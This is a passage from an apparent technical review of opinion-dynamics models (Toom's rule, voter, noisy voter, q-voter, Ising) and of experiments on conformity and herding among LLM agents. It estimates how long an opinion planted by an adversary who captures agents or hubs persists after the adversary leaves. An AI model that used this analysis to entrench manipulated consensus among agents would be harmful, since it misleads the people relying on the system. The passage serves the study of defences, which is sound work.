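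Muñoz, de los Santos and Telo da Gama, in *Generic two-phase coexistence in nonequilibrium systems*, explain why by drawing a right-angled triangle around a patch of A agents in a region of B, with the triangle's long side facing north-east. Every A agent along that side has a B neighbour to the north and another to the east, so it switches to B. The next diagonal row then switches for the same reason. Along the other two sides, the B agents just outside the triangle have at most one A neighbour and stay at B. The patch therefore shrinks from the north-east by one row per round and can't grow in the other directions. A patch twenty rows deep is gone after about twenty rounds.

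In the Ising model without a field, the edge of a droplet of radius r moves inward at a speed proportional to 1/r, so large droplets shrink slowly and even a weak bias can make them grow. Under Toom's rule, the edge moves inward at a speed that hardly depends on the droplet's size. A weak bias slows the shrinking of a large droplet but doesn't reverse it, so no critical droplet exists until the bias or the noise passes a threshold.

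A disfavoured state can last a long time even when the bias against it is quite strong. Ray and colleagues studied a generalisation of Toom's rule on a triangular grid in which errors towards the favoured opinion were seven times as likely as errors away from it. The disfavoured state's lifetime grew exponentially with the side length of the grid as long as the two error probabilities added up to less than about 6.7%.

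In *Resolution of Toom's rule paradox*, Bennett traces the difference to irreversibility. A magnet in equilibrium has a free energy, and any field, however weak, makes it lower in one of the magnet's two states than in the other. Toom's rule has no such free energy because influence runs in only one direction. An agent responds to its northern neighbour but doesn't influence it in return, whereas two atoms in an Ising magnet always affect each other equally.

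Other one-sided rules work too. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) studied rules that make each site follow the majority of some set of cells in the 3 × 3 block around it. They proved that, when all sites update at once, such a rule can hold either state against weak biased noise if and only if the set of cells changes when rotated by half a turn. The rule fails if each site counts itself and its four direct neighbours, but works if each site counts its north-eastern neighbour instead of itself.

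The proof doesn't cover agents that update one at a time, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents do. But when Pajouheshgar and colleagues simulated the rule with the north-eastern neighbour using one-at-a-time updates, it still held the disfavoured state at noise levels up to about 4%, even when all the noise favoured the other opinion. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026) likewise describes Toom's original rule as stable when sites don't update together.

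Language-model agents have no energy function that would force their influence to be mutual, so one agent may read another's messages without being read in return, or give them more weight than its own messages receive. Unequal influence alone doesn't protect a manipulated opinion, since Toom's rule depends on a particular arrangement that removes patches of dissent from one side. But it means that a manipulated opinion could last longer among agents on a network than the Ising model predicts.

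The average response curve also doesn't always reveal such protection. Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained small neural networks to find new update rules, and three of the rules they examined could hold both states on a grid. When the researchers replaced each site's neighbours with the population average, the calculation predicted only one steady state at every level of noise. So when agents see only some of the others, a response curve that crosses the line once doesn't prove that the population will recover.

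## What does the voter model predict after the influence ends?

In the bistable populations of the last two sections, agents exaggerate the majority they see. At β = 2 and without a bias, an Ising agent facing 75% B answers B 88% of the time. In the voter model, an agent copies one other agent at random, so it answers B 75% of the time when facing the same majority, and the population has no tendency to move towards either opinion. The manipulated opinion can still become permanent, because random copying eventually makes everyone agree, and unanimity is an absorbing state, which the population cannot leave.

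### Why the odds equal the share

In the voter model, one randomly chosen agent at each step adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced this rule in 1973 to describe two species competing for territory, and Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett studied it as a model of voters in 1975. In a fully connected population, where every other agent is a neighbour, an agent's expected opinion is m. On the graph of the Curie-Weiss equation, the response curve would lie exactly on the straight line, so every value of m is a steady state on average and the population is not drawn toward any of them.

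To see what happens in a single run, suppose that n of N agents hold A. For n to rise by one, the step has to pick one of the N − n agents at B, and that agent has to copy one of the n agents at A:

P(n rises) = (N − n)/N × n/(N − 1)

For n to fall, the step has to pick an agent at A that then copies one at B:

P(n falls) = n/N × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The two probabilities are equal, so the expected value of n never changes. But n itself moves at random until it reaches 0 or N, where it stops. B's final share is therefore either zero or one, so its expected value is the probability of ending in unanimous B. Since the expected share never changes, this probability equals B's share at the start. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, calls the probability of reaching a given consensus the exit probability, and derives it from the same conservation of the expected share.

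If an adversary leaves when 35 of fifty agents hold B, the population therefore has a 70% chance of ending permanently at B and a 30% chance of ending permanently at A. Redner also gives the average time this takes, in rounds of N updates, when B's share is b:

T = −N [b ln b + (1 − b) ln(1 − b)]

For N = 50 and b = 0.7, the formula gives about 31 rounds. It assumes a large population, and an exact calculation for fifty agents gives about 29. By the formulas in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (Sood, Antal and Redner, 2007), runs that end at B take 26 rounds on average and runs that end at A take 42, so an experiment that stops after thirty rounds would miss a larger share of the recoveries than of the captures. Averaging over many runs would not help, because the average share of agents at B stays at 70% throughout.

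In a voter model with fifty agents, each agent that the adversary converts adds two percentage points to the chance that B becomes permanent, whether it is the first or the fortieth. The Ising model, by contrast, has a threshold. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.1, the adversary has to bring B to about 60%, and a smaller push usually has no lasting effect.

### Grids and hubs

On a ring of N agents, the average time to unanimity grows as N², so going from 50 to 500 agents multiplies it by about 100. On a square grid it grows as N ln N, and the same increase multiplies it by about 16. On grids of three or more dimensions it grows as N, as in a fully connected population, and the factor is about 10. As long as every agent has the same number of neighbours, the probability that the population settles on an opinion still equals the share of agents that held it at the start.

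*Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), explains the role of dimension by tracing opinions back in time. An agent copied its opinion from a neighbour, which had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. This path is a random walk. If the paths of two agents meet, both agents hold copies of the same original opinion. In one or two dimensions, two random walks are certain to meet eventually, so any two agents come to agree even on an infinite grid. In three dimensions, the walks may never meet, and both opinions survive forever on an infinite grid.

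According to the same review, the voter model has no surface tension, the effect that makes small patches shrink in the Ising model. A voter at the edge of a patch copies A or B in proportion to how many of its neighbours hold each, so the edge wanders and becomes more ragged but doesn't move inwards on average. The voter model therefore has no critical droplet, and a patch of dissent's chance of taking over is proportional to its size.

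When some agents have more neighbours than others, the odds depend on which agents the adversary converts. Sood and colleagues proved that each agent's contribution to the odds is proportional to its number of neighbours. Suppose five agents have twenty neighbours each and the other 45 have four each. If only those five hold B when the adversary leaves, they are 10% of the agents, but their neighbour counts add up to 100 of the total 280, so B has a 36% chance of becoming permanent.

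This result assumes that agents copy opinions from their neighbours. Sood and colleagues also study the reverse rule, in which a randomly chosen agent imposes its opinion on a random neighbour. Hubs are then overwritten most often, so an agent's influence on the final outcome is inversely proportional to its number of neighbours, and the same five hubs give B only a 2% chance of taking over the population. To estimate how much damage a captured hub can do, a designer therefore needs to know whether agents copy opinions from their neighbours or have opinions imposed on them.

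### What committed agents leave behind

In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003), Mobilia added one biased agent, a "zealot", to an infinite grid. In one or two dimensions, the zealot drew the whole population towards its own opinion. In three or more, its influence weakened with distance. This zealot could be persuaded but spontaneously returned to its favourite opinion, whereas later work mostly uses agents that never change their opinion.

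In a fully connected population with z committed agents per ordinary one, all stating B, the ordinary agents' expected opinion is simply the visible opinion, m_seen. Their collective opinion then follows

dm/dt = (m − z)/(1 + z) − m = −z(1 + m)/(1 + z)

A's share is therefore multiplied by e^(−zt/(1+z)) over t rounds. With 35 committed and 50 ordinary agents, as in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, z is 0.7 and A loses about a third of its remaining share every round.

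Since the exit probability equals the share at the moment of departure, the same formula gives the lasting effect of an attack. If all fifty ordinary agents start at A and the 35 committed agents leave after t rounds, the chance of permanent B is

1 − e^(−zt/(1+z))

This probability is 34% after one round, 71% after three and 98% after ten. A single committed agent needs about 61 rounds to give B a 70% chance, and if it never leaves, it is certain to convert everyone eventually. The number of committed agents affects only how fast they convert the others, so the voter model has no tipping threshold.

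If a defender keeps some agents committed to A, the population returns to A after the adversary's agents leave. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) shows that when both sides have committed agents, the average opinion settles at the balance among them, however many ordinary agents there are. With five agents committed to A and the adversary's 35 committed to B, the ordinary agents settle at (5 − 35)/40 = −0.75, where +1 is unanimous A and −1 is unanimous B. Once the 35 leave, B can no longer become permanent, because the ordinary agents can always copy one of the five. Their average distance from unanimous A halves about every eight rounds. A single agent committed to A also guarantees a return, but the halving time is then 35 rounds.

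With equal numbers of committed agents on both sides, the population never settles. Mobilia and colleagues found that the spread of m around zero is proportional to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of committed agents on each side, and hardly depends on the number of ordinary agents. In a population of 1,000, sixteen committed agents on each side keep m within about 0.18 of zero most of the time. With one on each side, every value of m is equally likely.

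### Agents that sometimes choose for themselves

Everything permanent in the voter model depends on agents never choosing an opinion that they haven't seen. Alan Kirman dropped this assumption in a 1993 model of herding among financial traders, and Boris Granovsky and Neal Madras analysed the same idea in 1995 as the noisy voter model. With probability a, an agent ignores the others and picks A or B at random. Otherwise, it copies. Its expected opinion is (1 − a)m, which gives

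dm/dt = −am, so the mean of m after t rounds is m(0) e^(−at)

This holds at any population size, because the response is linear in m and chance fluctuations in m cancel out on average. With a = 0.01, the average effect of an attack halves every 69 rounds.

Single runs do depend on population size. In *Herding and idiosyncratic choices*, Artime, Carro and colleagues (2018) derive how often a fully connected population has each value of m in the long run. The most likely states are the two unanimous ones when a is below 2/(N + 2), and an even split when a is above it. *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) describes these distributions as U-shaped and bell-shaped, respectively.

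The U shape appears roughly when aN is below 2, so that fewer than one agent per round independently chooses A. One committed agent on each side has exactly the borderline effect, because an ordinary agent then copies one of the two with probability 2/(N + 2), which amounts to picking an opinion at random. More generally, *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) treats committed agents as a change in how often ordinary agents copy and how often they choose independently.

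With fifty agents and a = 0.01, aN is 0.5, and at least 45 of the agents agree 63% of the time. Suppose they are all at B. About once every four rounds, one of them picks A on its own, and its opinion then has a one in fifty chance of spreading to everyone. The population therefore switches to A after roughly 4 × 50 = 200 rounds. The wait is about 2/a whatever the value of N, because a larger population produces more dissenters but gives each of them a smaller chance. In a fully connected Ising population, by contrast, the lifetime of the metastable state grows exponentially with N.

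In a population of 5,000 with the same a, aN is 50. Every run moves smoothly away from unanimity along the average curve towards an even split, then fluctuates around that split by about 0.14. So an experimenter who saw fifty agents hold a manipulated opinion for a hundred rounds could wrongly conclude that thousands would hold it too.

### Adding a bias

So far, neither opinion has had an advantage. Sood and colleagues add one by making agents at the favoured opinion less likely to reconsider. If A is favoured, each change of opinion is r times as likely to go from B to A as from A to B, whatever the current share. With k agents at A, the probability of ending in unanimous A becomes

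(1 − r^(−k)) / (1 − r^(−N))

and B gets the rest. The table shows the chance of permanent B when B holds 70% at the adversary's departure:

| Advantage of A (r) | 50 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 70% | 70% |
| 1.02 | 59% | 29% |
| 1.05 | 43% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 23% | 0.3% |

A small bias matters more in a larger population, because reaching unanimity takes more steps and the bias acts on each of them.

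A bias toward A, however strong, has no effect once every agent holds B, because it only acts when agents with different opinions meet. If the adversary stays until the last agent has switched, the population remains at B permanently, whether r is 1 or 1.1. If the adversary leaves while one agent of fifty still holds A, the whole population has a 9% chance of returning to A at r = 1.1, compared with 2% without the bias.

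Independent choices keep producing such agents. With a = 0.001 and no bias, A replaces unanimous B after about 2,000 rounds, for either 50 or 200 agents. With r = 1.1, the wait for an independent choice of A that goes on to take over is about 440 rounds for 50 agents and 110 for 200. The manipulated opinion therefore disappears sooner in larger populations when there is a bias, much as it does on an Ising grid where one droplet is enough to flip the whole grid.

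The independent choices may also be biased. If agents choosing independently pick A nine times out of ten, the average opinion moves to +0.8 instead of zero, still at rate a.

### When copying is not proportional

The voter model is a borderline case, and slight changes to how agents respond to the number of neighbours holding each opinion can give it two attracting states. In *The non-linear q-voter model*, Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras (2009) let an agent consult q randomly chosen neighbours, with repeats allowed. The agent adopts their opinion if all q agree, and otherwise switches with probability ε. With q = 1, this is the ordinary voter model.

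With q = 2 and ε = 0, an agent changes its mind only if both of the agents it consults disagree with it. In a fully connected population, this gives

dm/dt = m(1 − m²)/2

Any majority now tends to grow, so the population moves away from an even split and toward unanimity, where it stays. If k of fifty agents hold A, the probability that all of them end up holding A equals the probability of getting fewer than k heads in 49 tosses of a fair coin. When 35 agents hold B, B wins 99.8% of the time, compared with 70% in the standard voter model.

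Starnini and colleagues describe this as a difference between consensus through chance and consensus through drift. The number of rounds needed to reach consensus is proportional to N in the voter model, but typically only to ln N when there is drift towards the majority.

In majority-rule models, the way ties are broken can introduce a bias. In a model that Serge Galam developed, agents meet in random groups and everyone in a group adopts its majority opinion. With groups of three, whichever opinion starts above 50% wins in a large population. Groups of four can tie. If ties always go to A, B needs about 77% to win, so a population that an attack left at 70% B would recover. B would fall to 65% after one round of meetings, then to 57% and 42% in the next two rounds, and eventually disappear. A population left at 80% B would become unanimously B, even though the tie-breaking rule favours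 A.

Unlike the plain voter model, nonlinear copying can sustain a manipulated opinion even when agents sometimes choose independently. Artime and colleagues make the probability of switching proportional to the share of agents who disagree, raised to a power α. With α = 2, which is the same as consulting two agents, a large population has two stable majorities as long as fewer than a third of all choices are independent and those choices are evenly split. If a tenth are independent, the stable majorities are at m = ±0.88. With ordinary copying and the same share of independent choices, m halves every seven rounds.

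If the independent choices all go to A, the same equation with one-sided noise gives

dm/dt = (1 − m)[a + (1 − a)m(1 + m)/2]

The B state then exists only when a is below 1/9. At a = 0.1, it lies at m = −2/3, with 83% of agents at B, and the unstable point is at m = −1/3. At a = 0.12, the B state no longer exists, and the population returns to A from any starting point. The limit of 1/9 plays the same role as the spinodal in the Ising model.

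*Universality of noise-induced transitions in nonlinear voter models* (2025) reports that nonlinear voter models that change continuously from one stable state to two follow the same mathematical laws as the Ising model near its critical point. An experimenter who finds Ising-like behaviour in a population of agents therefore can't infer that the agents use the tanh curve. Each agent might instead consult two or three others and follow them only when they agree.

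If α is below one, agents weight minorities more heavily than their numbers justify, and the population moves towards an even split. Starnini and colleagues report that in this case no number of committed agents, all on one side, can bring the others to consensus. Artime and colleagues also found that a second state can arise when agents grow more reluctant to switch the longer they hold an opinion, a kind of memory discussed later.

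### Comparing the rules by their response slope

These models describe agents differently, but we can compare them by their response slope. When an agent's answer depends on its own opinion, as in the q-voter rule, the slope refers to the average over agents at A and at B. The comparison assumes that every agent sees every other agent.

| Response slope | Example | After the influence ends | Effect of adding agents |
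|---|---|---|---|
| Below one everywhere | Copying, with 10% random choice (slope 0.9) | The average effect halves every 7 rounds | Single runs follow the average more closely |
| Exactly one | Voter model | The average stays put; each run ends in unanimous A or B | Reaching unanimity takes longer, in proportion to N |
| Above one around the middle | Ising with β = 2; consulting two agents, with 10% random choice (slope 1.35) | The population can stay near B if the bias is small enough | The B state lasts exponentially longer |

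As in the Ising model, there is only one steady state if the slope is below one everywhere. A slope above one somewhere makes a second stable state possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Whether a population recovers can depend on where it starts as well as on the slope at an even split. With q = 4 and ε = 0.23, the q-voter's slope there is slightly below one, and a population left at 70% B returns to an even split. But the curve is steeper further out, and a population left at 90% B becomes unanimously B. Castellano and colleagues found this dependence on the starting point only in fully connected populations. On a square grid, chance fluctuations removed it.

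The slope also doesn't determine whether a state is absorbing. Unanimous B is absorbing if an agent facing it never answers A. In the biased voter model with r = 1.1, the slope at unanimous B is about 1.1, so the state is unstable and even a single agent at A tends to gain followers. But a population that is exactly at B stays there forever, because no such agent appears. The metastable B state of an Ising population isn't absorbing, because agents sometimes answer A even when all the others answer B. It is stable against a few dissenters, though, and the hysteresis of this bistable rule preserves B because dissent doesn't spread.

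An experimenter can tell the two apart by switching a few agents back to A and then letting them update like the rest. If five of fifty agents are switched in a unanimous B population, A takes over 10% of the time in the voter model and 38% of the time with a bias of r = 1.1. If agents switch only when two others they consult both disagree with them, A takes over about four times in ten billion.

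## Do LLM agents update their opinions as these models assume?

When language-model agents choose between two options and can see how many others chose each, their probability of choosing an option usually rises along an S-shaped curve as its share of the others' choices grows. The Ising model assumes this kind of curve, while the voter model assumes that the probability is proportional to the share. But some agents are so biased toward one option that the others' choices hardly affect them, and agents that give their opinions as numbers often average them instead. The same language model can respond strongly to other agents in one experiment and nearly ignore them in another.

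### Agents that see everyone's opinion

De Marzo and colleagues measured response curves for nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. For each model and each of 100 opinion pairs, they estimated how often an agent chose A at different values of m and fitted the Ising response curve, P(A) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}. The curves for almost all models and opinion pairs coincided when plotted against β(m + h) instead of m, as they should if this formula is right.

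How much this tells us about copying depends on β. At β = 2 with no bias, the curve differs from proportional copying by up to 13 percentage points, which is easy to detect. At β = 0.8, it stays within two points of a straight line with a slope of 0.7, which describes agents that copy 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random. Telling these two rules apart would take thousands of answers at each value of m. The difference matters little for persistence, since both rules have only one steady state.

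The ends of the curve matter more because they determine whether a unanimous B state can ever end, even though a difference of a few percentage points there hardly affects the fit to the whole curve. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the formula gives an agent facing unanimous B a 2.7% chance of answering A, but the sampling cutoff described earlier could reduce this to zero in the open-weight models and make unanimity absorbing.

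The researchers also checked how much the curves depend on the set-up, using three opinion pairs. With Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, they tried five introductions to the list of opinions. The original presented the list as the opinions of other AI agents, and the others presented it as the views of fellow assistants, a survey, a group discussion or simply a statement of positions. The curves stayed S-shaped with every wording, but β and h shifted, and the researchers warn that a pair could be bistable with one prompt and monostable with another. Near the spinodal, a small shift is enough to make that difference. Changing the sampling temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 had little effect.

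They tested the same three models with populations of 20 to 500 agents. As the list of opinions grew longer, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias h tended to shrink. Metastable states may therefore last even longer in large populations than the earlier calculations suggest, since those kept β and h fixed. At β = 2, for example, going from 50 to 200 agents raises the exponential factor in the lifetime from 7 to 2,400 if the bias stays at 0.2, or to 5 × 10^13 if the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

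### Do more capable models conform more?

De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model from each of three families. The larger model had a higher β for most opinion pairs, but the difference was large only in Qwen2.5, where the larger model also had much smaller biases. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the larger model had slightly stronger biases, which partly offsets the effect of a higher β. The researchers expect collective misalignment to become more of a problem as models improve.

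A later experiment, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. Agents based on 13 models each chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some populations, agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts changed every model's choices, but the effect was smaller in models that scored higher on a general capability index. The rank correlation between capability score and effect size was −0.85 when the list was sorted by popularity and −0.55 when it wasn't.

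The two studies may disagree partly because of how much their models reasoned. Models that reason before they answer herded less in the song experiment, whereas De Marzo and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. The studies also differ in what they measure. β describes how steeply agents respond to the majority, while Hashemi and colleagues measured how far a population ended up from its independent judgement. That distance also depends on how strong the independent judgement is, so a model with strong independent judgement can have a high β and still herd little.

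Once a song became popular in these populations, its popularity did not reliably drift back towards what independent agents preferred. But agents never withdrew a recommendation, so the early choices stayed in the counts that later agents saw. The result therefore doesn't show that an opinion would last once agents could no longer see what caused it.

### Agents that see four neighbours

De Nobili put three small open-weight models on square grids and told each agent the states, yes or no, of its four neighbours. The prompt then asked what state the agent would like to have, without giving it any topic. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of a yes:

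ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = 2(h̃ + J̃k)

Here k is the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no. The coupling J̃ and the bias h̃ already include the factor β. The last column of the table gives the exponent De Nobili used to compare the grids with a real magnet.

| Model | Coupling J̃ | Bias h̃ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.35 at the lowest sampling temperature | about 2.8 at the same temperature | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
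| Phi-4 mini | near 0 throughout | about 2.7, falling to near 0 at a sampling temperature of 0.3 | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 to 0.2 | about 1.3 at a sampling temperature of 0.4 | 2.01 ± 0.04 |

At low sampling temperatures, the bias is far larger than the coupling in all three models. These grids reach agreement mainly because every agent prefers the same word, and only slightly because agents influence one another.

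To compare Llama's values with the spinodal, suppose that the agents respond to the average opinion of the whole population instead of to four neighbours. Then k becomes 4m, which gives β = 4J̃ = 1.4 and h = h̃/(4J̃) = 2.0. At β = 1.4, the opposite state can withstand a bias of only 0.11, and no β would let it withstand a bias of 2.0. Even if all four neighbours are at no, the fitted rule gives a 94% chance of yes, so a grid that an adversary had turned entirely to no would return to yes within a few rounds. (The 94% is partly an extrapolation, because the fit gives more weight to common situations, and agents on a grid that is mostly at yes rarely have four neighbours at no.)

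Even without the bias, a majority for either opinion would fade on this grid, because Llama's coupling of 0.35 is below Onsager's threshold of 0.4407. The same agents could sustain either majority in a fully connected population without a bias, because their β of 1.4 is above the threshold of 1 for that case.

### What the exponents mean

A magnet's magnetisation fluctuates strongly near its critical temperature. De Nobili measured the equivalent fluctuations in grids of language models as N/T times the variance of |m|, where m is the magnetisation and T is the sampling temperature, and found the temperature at which they peaked. In a two-dimensional Ising magnet, the height of the peak grows as L^1.75, where L is the side length of the grid. If the language-model grids followed the same laws, all three exponents would be 1.75.

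Only Phi-4 mini's exponent matches. De Nobili considers this a coincidence, since the model's coupling is almost zero and a magnet without coupling has no critical point. But fully independent agents would give an exponent of 0, so the growth remains unexplained. The fitted formula may miss some of the influence between agents, or some runs may not have settled.

Mistral's exponent of 2 probably has a simpler cause, which is the pooling of two sets of runs with different values of |m|. In half of the runs, De Nobili swapped yes and no throughout to cancel the agents' preference for one of them. At a sampling temperature of 1.2, |m| settled near 1.0 in one half and near 0.5 in the other. Pooling the halves gives |m| a variance of about 0.06 at any grid size. Multiplied by N, this variance grows as L², which gives an exponent of 2. On a 35 × 35 grid, pooling would account for about 64 of the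 roughly 80 units De Nobili measured.

### Is influence mutual?

A system satisfies detailed balance if, in the long run, every change from one configuration to another happens as often as the reverse change. The Ising model under Glauber's rule has this property, while Toom's rule, which can protect a disfavoured opinion on a large grid, doesn't. Whether language-model agents satisfy detailed balance therefore matters for persistence.

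De Nobili has only indirect evidence that LLM agents don't update their opinions as these models assume. Grids with odd and even side lengths gave different exponents, most clearly for Llama. De Nobili argues that this shouldn't happen in equilibrium and that persistent circular flows between configurations could explain it. But the grids were small, and odd grids that wrap around at the edges differ from even ones in other ways too. De Nobili leaves a direct test to future work.

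Such a test could use the same kind of update records. Under the logistic rule above, two neighbouring agents satisfy detailed balance only if each gives the other's opinion the same weight. For example, if agents give more weight to the first neighbour in their list, and that is always the northern one, each agent influences its southern neighbour more than that neighbour influences it. An experimenter could fit a separate coupling for each position in the list and compare them. Shuffling the list before every update, as De Marzo and colleagues do, removes this particular asymmetry.

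For the fully connected populations of De Marzo and colleagues, we can define a free energy for any response curve, whether or not it follows the tanh formula. This is possible because agents update one at a time and their answers depend on how many others hold each opinion. The number of agents at A can therefore only move up or down by one, and in the long run it must make each upward step as often as the matching downward step.

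### Agents that know their last answer

The agents in these grids and fully connected populations don't see their own previous answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told each agent its previous answer to a yes-or-no question and the percentage of its ten peers who had given the opposite answer. They used 45 questions about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI, and repeated each combination of question, previous answer and level of disagreement thirty times.

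Here too, the probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, but the curve's position varied with the model and the direction of the switch. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tested on fewer questions, switched when only a minority did. On questions about attitudes, Gemini agents had a 50% chance of switching from yes to no when 63% of their peers disagreed, but they reached the same chance of switching from no to yes only when 93% disagreed.

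Thresholds like these can keep a population divided. If they were perfectly sharp, an agent whose opinion is yes would switch only when fewer than 37% of its peers said yes, and an agent whose opinion is no would switch only when more than 93% did. Between 37% and 93%, no agent would switch. If an adversary moved the population from 90% yes to 50% and then left, the population would stay at 50%. The real curves aren't perfectly sharp, so agents would still switch occasionally and the population could drift.

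With a threshold below one half, by contrast, a population can return to an even split after a small disturbance, as well as to unanimity on either side. Suppose agents switch in either direction as soon as 30% of their peers disagree. When the population is split 60 to 40, agents on both sides see enough disagreement to keep switching, which moves the population towards an even split. Once the larger group exceeds 70%, its members stop switching while those in the smaller group continue, so the population becomes unanimous.

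The prompt in these tests explicitly told the agent to take its peers' responses into account. The thresholds might be higher without that instruction.

### Opinions on a scale

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* asked agents for opinions between 0 and 100, so they didn't have to choose a side. It measured their coupling gain, which is how far an agent's answer moves for each point of change in one neighbour's stated opinion. The table gives this gain for five commercial models available in June 2026, along with two results for groups.

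| Model | Coupling gain with one neighbour | Pull of a group that argues in text | Change in a group's final average per point of its starting average, on a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 or less | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | about 0.01 or less | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | about 0.01 or less | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

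A population may not recover even if its coupling gain is below one, because these agents also weigh their own current opinions. If an agent gives its neighbours a weight of 0.43 and its own opinion the remaining 0.57, and an adversary lowers everyone's opinion by ten points, the agent's next answer will also be ten points lower. Its response slope, which measures how much its answer changes with the whole population's opinion, is therefore one.

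On debatable claims, such as those about remote work and nuclear power, groups behaved almost exactly like this. Their average opinion ended within about 1.5 points of where it started. As in the voter model, nothing pulls the average back. But individual opinions move towards one another instead of jumping between two extremes, so a group doesn't have to end at one of them. If an adversary lowered the average by 20 points, it would stay about 20 points lower after the manipulation stopped, even if the group hadn't passed a tipping threshold.

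The models behaved differently on questions with a known answer, such as what percentage of the Earth's surface is covered by water (about 71%). Groups of Qwen agents settled near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, and GPT-5.5 and Claude groups nearly did. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started. So on this question, the first three models would recover from manipulation and the other two would not, at least within the length of the experiment. The groups had only six to ten agents and ran for a few rounds, so a pull of 1% per round towards the right answer would have been hard to detect.

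The table also shows that an agent's response to one neighbour poorly predicts its behaviour in a group. When six agents argued in text, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points between their members' opinions, while the other models' groups were still 59 to 76 points apart. DeepSeek has the highest coupling gain with one neighbour, yet its groups stayed divided. Across sixteen models, a whole group's pull on an agent predicted convergence much better; its correlation with the final spread was −0.70.

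The coupling gain may not measure social influence either, because an anonymous number in the prompt moved agents about as much as the same number presented as a neighbour's opinion.

### Fitting discussions with classical opinion models

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) compared several classical opinion-updating rules on discussions among thirty agents that wrote posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. A separate language model scored the opinion in each post from −1 to +1. The researchers fitted each agent's next opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' opinions, its initial opinion and a fixed opinion, the same for all agents, that represents their bias.

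Adding the bias term reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Agents' initial opinions received a weight of at most 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly restated them. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely improved the predictions.

These weights imply that the groups would recover quickly. If all opinions shift by the same amount, the fraction of the shift left after one step is the agent's weight on its own current opinion plus its weight on its neighbours' opinions. This sum ranges from 0.61 for Gemma 3 on vaccines to 0.83 for Gemma 3 on gun control, so an adversary's effect on the average opinion would halve every 1.4 to 3.6 steps.

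Two features of the method weaken this conclusion. A weighted average is a linear rule, so it can't have two separate stable states, whatever the data. Also, until an agent writes its first post, Probine and colleagues use a score for the prompt that assigned its opinion. If posts generally score higher than these prompts, the change from prompt score to post score would look like a pull towards a shared opinion. The researchers caution that the bias term may partly reflect how they measured opinions.

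What agents see also affects how their opinions change in debates between pairs. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. Llama 3.2 3B agents usually drifted towards agreement, while Gemma 3 4B agents hardly moved in 100 rounds. When the researchers added the opinions of an agent's neighbours to its prompt, the Gemma agents began to move too, mostly towards agreement if they had enough contact with the other side. So even if a model's agents never change their opinions in one experiment, they may still do so when the prompt changes.

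### Predicting whole communities

An Ising-type rule can also predict discussions in which agents exchange arguments. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, that discussed either political statements or maths problems with two possible answers. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise. In each of eight rounds, every agent read messages from its friendly and unfriendly connections, chose a side and wrote a message giving one reason for its choice.

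The researchers fitted the log-odds of an agent's next choice as the sum of its own bias and the influence of its neighbours, with separate couplings for friendly and unfriendly neighbours. For four small models, this rule predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%. This measure gives equal weight to agents that switch and agents that don't, so always predicting no change scores 50%. When predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions, the rule scored between 61% and 77%. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its accuracy for the next round was 80% to 82%.

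For three of the four small models, the rule did no better than chance when it left out influence between agents, so these agents clearly affected one another. But El and colleagues didn't compare their rule with proportional copying, so this result doesn't establish an S-shaped response.

They also report that the communities operate below a critical temperature, in the range where a magnet stays ordered. They varied the noise in the fitted rule and found that the majority fluctuated most at a noise level higher than the real one. But agents that share a bias and ignore one another can produce such a peak too. Their fluctuation, measured as N times the variance of |m|, rises towards 1 as noise weakens the majority, then falls to about 0.36 once the majority has disappeared. The peak alone therefore doesn't show that a community could sustain either of two opinions.

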